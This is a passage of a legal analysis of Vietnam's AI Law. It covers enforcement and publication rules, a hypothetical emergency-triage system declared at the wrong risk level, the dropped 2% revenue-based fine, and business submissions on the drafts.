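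Once a sanctioning decree covers the AI Law's duties, officials will also have to penalise violations within a time limit. The draft decree on the digital technology industry set a general limit of one year, and two years for some violations, including those related to sandbox trials, intellectual property and investment incentives, according to index.vn. Under the general law, the period starts when the violation ends or, if it is still under way, when an official discovers it. A provider that keeps an unassessed high-risk system in use therefore cannot avoid a penalty simply by waiting a year.

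### Foreign providers

Article 14(6) requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a local contact or, for some systems, a local presence or representative. This gives officials someone to ask for documents or notify of an order. The article does not make the contact liable for the provider's fines or require a contact for medium-risk or low-risk systems.

Officials may find it easier to act against the Vietnamese customer than the foreign provider. If a bank in Hanoi uses a foreign credit-scoring system, they can order the bank to stop using it even if the provider does not respond. This option is not available for an app that a foreign company offers directly to consumers for private use, because there is no local deployer.

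Cybersecurity rules offer another route in some cases. On 4 September 2026, the official gazette published a decree that covers suspending information systems, ordering their shutdown and withdrawing domain names (Công báo, 2026). In August, VnEconomy (2026) described a decree that lets the authorities block access to online services. The decree also lets cybersecurity forces request a temporary suspension of payment accounts and digital wallets, for example when an account receives illegal funds or operates under a fake identity. These measures could cut off a foreign deepfake service that takes payments for fraud, but they would apply much less obviously to a foreign provider that had only failed to appoint a contact point.

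### Publication and the enforcement record

Article 28(4) requires the authorities to publish the conclusions of inspections and checks, and decisions to impose administrative penalties, as the law provides. Under Article 8, results published on the one-stop portal must not reveal state secrets, business secrets or personal data. A large company could lose far more from a published finding that it misclassified a medical system than from a fine of VND 200 million.

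The public is less certain to learn of every suspension. An order under Article 10 or 12 to halt a system is not necessarily a penalty decision. A published conclusion might include the order, but an urgent order after an incident could come well before any conclusion exists.

No inspection, suspension, recall or fine under the AI Law appears to have become public by early December 2026. This does not show that companies are complying, because the portal has been open for just over three months, many older systems still have extra time to comply, and the duties companies are most likely to neglect have no known fine. Officials may also have sent questions or requested corrections without publicizing it.

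### Example: a high-risk system declared as medium-risk

Suppose a company in Da Nang sells hospitals software that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first, and that Decision 33/2026 lists this kind of software as high-risk. In October 2026, the company declares the software medium-risk on the portal, which lets it avoid the conformity assessment, the stricter duties in Article 14 and periodic checks. It gets no extra time to comply because it puts the software into use that same month.

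The company's notification describes software for sorting emergency patients, so an official who compares that description with the list will see the mismatch. If nobody compares them, the company may go unnoticed until officials pick it for a sample check or a hospital complains.

Once the Ministry of Science and Technology starts a check, it can ask for the classification dossier and an explanation of how the software works. If asked, the company must explain that the software ranks patients by symptoms, age and vital signs, but it can refuse to hand over the code. Article 28 gives the Ministry a strong basis to demand the training data if it needs the data to find out why the software ranks some patients wrongly.

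The Ministry can then order the company to reclassify the software, add documents or suspend its use. Even reclassification could take the software offline, because Article 13 allows a high-risk system into use only after a conformity assessment, which this software has never had. If the company may do the assessment itself, the software might return fairly quickly. If an outside body must certify it, the process could take longer, since it was unclear in May which organisations were licensed to do this, according to VCI Legal.

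The hospitals would have to stop using the software as well, although they may have done nothing wrong. Article 10(2) lets a deployer rely on the provider's classification unless the deployer has changed the system in a way that adds risk. A hospital would be wise to have a backup method for sorting patients and a contract that specifies who pays for the disruption.

Whether the company misread the list or lied makes little difference to the suspension. Dishonesty would matter more for a fine, but no known decree sets a fine for either. If officials found that the company had also used patients' records unlawfully to train the software, they could pursue that separately under the personal data rules.

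If the software had already sent a heart attack patient to the back of the queue and the patient had died, the company would have to urgently fix, suspend or recall it and report the death within 72 hours, even if the Ministry was still checking the classification. The hospital would have to record the incident and help with the response. The Ministry could order a recall under Article 12, which it could not do under Article 10 for the wrong classification alone. The patient's family could also claim compensation without waiting for the Ministry to decide on the classification or a recall.

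## How the fine levels changed and how businesses responded

The bill that the Ministry of Science and Technology presented to the National Assembly on 21 November 2025 would have allowed fines of up to 2% of a company's annual revenue. The Assembly passed the AI Law 19 days later without that percentage or any figure in its place.

### The penalty clause from draft to law

| Text | Ceiling | Base | Who sets the details |
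| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First public draft, 29 September 2025 | A percentage, not stated | Previous year's global revenue, for serious violations by large organisations | Government |
| Version 2.0, 6 October | None | None | Government, for AI violations that existing law did not cover |
| Version 5.0, 10 October | None | None | Government |
| Bill, 21 November | 2% for serious violations; 2% for repeat offenders; VND 2 billion for organisations and VND 1 billion for individuals | Previous year's revenue; global revenue for repeat offenders; fixed sums | Not reported |
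| Law as passed, 10 December | None | None | Government, under Article 29(5) |

The details of the first draft come from Baker McKenzie (2025), a law-firm commentary. Many violations could have triggered the revenue-based fine, including failing to register a system or assess its conformity, obstructing an inspection and supplying false information. Several of these breaches have no known fine today. The firm wondered whether Vietnam would copy the European Union's AI Act, whose maximum fine it gave as 6% of global turnover, though the adopted act goes up to 7%.

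Version 2.0 appeared a week later in the name of Quốc hội (the National Assembly). Its penalty clause, Article 47, set no percentage-based fine and referred to the general law on administrative violations and the Penal Code. The Government was to define only AI violations that existing law did not already regulate, which would have kept an AI decree from duplicating, for example, a data protection fine. Quốc hội's version 5.0 dropped this limit four days later, and the enacted law also omits it.

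The figures for the November bill come from a report by the news site VietNamNet, which does not explain how the percentages and the fixed sums fit together. For any company with revenue above VND 100 billion, 2% is more than VND 2 billion, so the percentage would have made no difference to large companies if the fixed cap had applied to every violation. More likely, the fixed cap was for ordinary violations and the percentages were for serious or repeated ones.

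The VND 2 billion figure is the existing general maximum fine for organisations under Vietnam's law on administrative violations, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Phạt hành chính có thể tăng lên 1,5 tỉ đồng* (2026).

The figures were removed before the text was final. An English translation on compliancehub.wiki (2025), made from a version with the adoption date still blank, has no fine ceiling in Article 29. The Ministry does not appear to have publicly explained the removal.

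### Whether a 2% fine is current law

Article 29 of the AI Law contains no sum or percentage in the official English translation on the Government's news site, Báo Chính phủ. The enacted text therefore does not support reports on some compliance websites that the law allows fines of 2% of Vietnamese revenue, or VND 2 billion.

Both figures match the 21 November bill. The reference to "Vietnamese" revenue may come from the bill's distinction between ordinary and repeat offenders, since only repeat offenders faced a fine based on global revenue. VietNamNet's report refers simply to the organisation's revenue from the previous year.

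The VND 2 billion figure is closer to the truth, because the general maximum still limits the fines a future AI decree could impose. But the general law sets lower maximums for many fields, so an AI decree might not be able to go that high. The Government probably could not restore the 2% fine by decree, because a decree ranks below a statute, and the revenue-based fine for unlawful transfers of personal data abroad is based on the personal data statute.

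A proposed revision of the law on administrative violations would raise the general maximum fine to VND 3 billion for organisations and VND 1.5 billion for individuals. The Minister of Public Security, Lương Tam Quang, presented it to the National Assembly on 26 October 2026, according to VietNamNet's *Trình Quốc hội đề xuất phạt hành chính tối đa 1,5 tỷ* (2026).

### What 2% would have meant for a company

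Suppose a company has annual revenue of VND 500 billion, or about US$19 million. The ceilings compare as follows:

| Ceiling | Amount | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November bill, serious violation | VND 10 billion | 2% |
| November bill, fixed cap | VND 2 billion | 0.4% |
| Decree 401, highest fine | VND 200 million | 0.04% |

The revenue-based ceiling is 50 times the one in Decree 401. The difference could have been far greater for a foreign group that broke the law repeatedly. If the same company belonged to a group with global revenue of VND 50,000 billion, and officials counted all of that revenue, the ceiling would have been VND 1,000 billion.

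For companies with annual revenue below VND 10 billion, however, the fixed cap of VND 200 million is higher than 2% of revenue. Under Decree 401, a start-up with revenue of VND 2 billion could be fined up to a tenth of its revenue, whereas a 2% ceiling would have limited the fine to VND 40 million.

These are maximum fines, and officials might impose much less. The comparison shows only a difference in scale, since Decree 401 does not appear to cover the AI Law's duties.

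### From the draft decree to Decree 401

The Ministry's spring 2026 draft decree on the digital technology industry set a fixed maximum fine of VND 200 million. Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Loạt vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghệ số bị phạt* (2026) gives the same maximum for the final version, Decree 401. The final decree also kept the violations involving incentives for digital technology projects.

Penalties for violations related to sandbox trials may have moved to Decree 415. The draft set a two-year time limit for penalising these violations, which suggests that it covered them. Reports on Decree 401 do not mention them, but Decree 415, issued two weeks later, does penalise them. It is unclear whether the draft's suspensions and expulsions were kept.

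### What businesses objected to

The main public discussion between businesses and the drafters was a workshop in Hanoi on 15 October 2025. The Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI) organised it with the Ministry and the National Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment, according to VCCI (2025). Lawyers, academics and journalists also attended, as VietnamPlus' *Vietnam needs legal framework for safe, transparent AI development* reports.

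Participants commented on the draft of 10 October, which had no fine ceiling. This probably explains why the submissions from the law firm Lexcomm Vietnam and the technology company FPT Software do not discuss fine levels. The 2% figure became public five weeks later, leaving little time for consultation. Baker McKenzie did comment on the revenue-based fine in the first draft, warning that global companies would worry about consistent enforcement, but this was a law firm's commentary, not a submission from a company that might be fined.

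At the workshop, Trần Văn Trí (2025), director of the legal information site LuatVietnam, welcomed the draft as a necessary framework in *Góp ý Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*. He highlighted that businesses would classify their own systems, which other participants saw as a burden.

Lexcomm Vietnam's *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) objected to the draft AI Law's vague ban on systems that deliberately manipulate people until they lose their autonomy and suffer physical or mental harm. The draft had no test for loss of autonomy and did not specify what level of harm would count. The firm also asked for a definition of social credit scoring, which the draft banned in some circumstances, and wanted the ban on dangerous fake content to clearly target the people who use AI to make or spread it.

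The enacted law only partly met these objections. It dropped the specific ban on social scoring, so the term no longer needs a definition. Article 7 now prohibits acts by people and organisations, much as Lexcomm Vietnam had asked, instead of placing certain systems in an "unacceptable risk" category, as the November bill still did. The ban on deceptive simulations now covers only deliberate and systematic deception, but the meaning of "serious harm" remains open to argument. Officials will need a clearer test if a future decree attaches a fine to the ban.

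Version 5.0 of the draft let inspectors demand technical files, logs, training data, risk reports and compliance plans. Inspectors had to follow the laws on state secrets, personal data and network security, but the inspection article did not mention business secrets or intellectual property. Lexcomm Vietnam asked the drafters to add both and pointed to Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which protects confidential information.

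The drafters largely did so. Article 28 of the enacted law adds intellectual property law to the rules that govern a handover, and Article 31 protects business secrets. Inspectors can still demand training data, which may be as valuable to a company as its code.

Companies also benefited from a change that neither submission had requested. Under version 5.0, a court could presume that an AI system had caused the damage once the injured person had proved the damage and a connection with the system. The court could also hold a company's unjustified refusal to hand over technical data against the company. The enforcement chapter of the enacted law has neither rule, so an injured person may find it harder to prove a case that depends on how the system works internally.

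**Self-classification.** FPT Software's responsible AI adviser, Trần Vũ Hà Minh (2025), in *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, argued that providers could not classify systems consistently while "technical file" and "self-classification" lacked definitions. The submission also asked for:

- duties for developers, because a provider often cannot manage a system's risks without the developer's help;
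- permission to use outside assessors, which would make compliance more feasible for small companies;
- a simple notification before a suspected high-risk system reaches the market, in place of a licence.

Discussing suppliers with thousands of models worldwide, Lexcomm Vietnam suggested requiring self-classification and an initial conformity assessment only for systems that are on the Prime Minister's high-risk list or likely to be added to it.

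The enacted law keeps self-classification for all systems but does not require notification for low-risk ones. It lets providers use outside bodies for conformity assessment and gives developers duties after serious incidents. The main high-risk duties in Article 14 still fall on providers and deployers, so a provider that needs technical information from a developer should secure it by contract. Companies had to wait for Decree 142 for much of the detail.

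**Time to comply.** FPT Software's submission suggested a transition of 12 to 18 months for existing systems, and the enacted law has exactly those two periods. This looks like a concession, but the drafts had been more generous:

| Rule | Under version 5.0 | Under the enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans | 1 January 2027 | 1 March 2026 |
| High-risk duties for new systems | 1 July 2027 | 1 March 2026 |
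| High-risk duties for existing systems | 1 July 2029 | 1 March 2027, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance |

An existing high-risk system therefore has to comply 22 to 28 months earlier than it would have under version 5.0. The lack of a sanctioning decree makes up for some of that lost time, but only by delaying fines.

In early 2026, the software industry association BSA welcomed the Ministry's consultation on the draft implementing decree and a draft decision, but complained that six days to comment, including a weekend, was too short for a proper analysis. A joint letter from American business groups, BSA's *Quan ngại của Cộng đồng Doanh nghiệp Hoa Kỳ*, raised further concerns about the decree and called for clear, workable rules. The groups sent copies to the Ministry and to both countries' embassies. The Ministry does not appear to have published a reply to either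 document.

Neither the Lexcomm Vietnam submission nor the FPT Software submission mentions overlapping penalties, although version 5.0 had just removed the limit that would have prevented some overlap. Companies now depend mainly on the general rule against punishing a single violation twice.

### The case for stronger penalties

A fixed fine of VND 200 million may be too small to influence a large company. If an outside conformity assessment cost VND 300 million, a company that considered only the fine would save money by skipping the assessment and paying the maximum fine. Setting the maximum as a percentage of revenue avoids this problem because it rises with the company's revenue. It also gives small companies a lower maximum, as the start-up example shows.

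The current law also ranks harms oddly. A company can be fined up to 5% of its revenue for unlawfully transferring personal data abroad, but there is no known fine for putting an unassessed diagnostic system into a hospital, which could kill someone. Officials can suspend the system, and this may well cost the company more than a fine would. But if the suspension ends once the company has done the assessment, it does little to punish the company for having skipped it.

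The drafters had considered other ways to deter violations. Version 5.0 allowed compensation for harm from high-risk systems to exceed the usual civil-law level, expressly for deterrence and fairness. It also required providers and deployers of these systems to have liability insurance or equivalent financial security. The enacted law only encourages insurance and has no rule on higher compensation.

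The rules on liability without fault also changed. In version 5.0 of the draft, both the provider and the deployer were liable unless they could prove that they had taken all the required risk-management measures. Under the enacted law, this liability falls on the deployer, unless a contract lets it recover the money. The provider, which could most easily have made the system safer, may therefore have less reason to do so than under the draft.

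The Government is arguing for tougher penalties in general. According to Dân trí's *Đề xuất nâng mức phạt vi phạm hành chính tối đa* (2026), the revised law on administrative violations would raise the maximum fines and add coercive measures against people who delay complying with penalties.

The main argument against heavy fines is that many companies are new to AI and the rules are still incomplete. In its submission, FPT Software cites an Amazon Web Services estimate that nearly 170,000 Vietnamese companies, about 18% of the total, had adopted AI, 47,000 of them in 2024. Many begin with a chatbot, and FPT Software asked the state to give them guidance and templates early. A fine of 2% of revenue would be hard to justify for a company that misread a duty before the Government had explained it.

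That argument does not help a company that lies about a system's risk level or ignores repeated warnings. When the Assembly's science committee reviewed the November bill, its chair, Nguyễn Thanh Hải, asked for a similar distinction, with deliberate violations separated from negligence and from technical failures that nobody could reasonably foresee, VietNamNet reports. Article 29 of the enacted law refers only to a violation's nature, severity and consequences, so it would take a future decree to set different fines for a provider that misclassified its system by mistake and one that did so on purpose.
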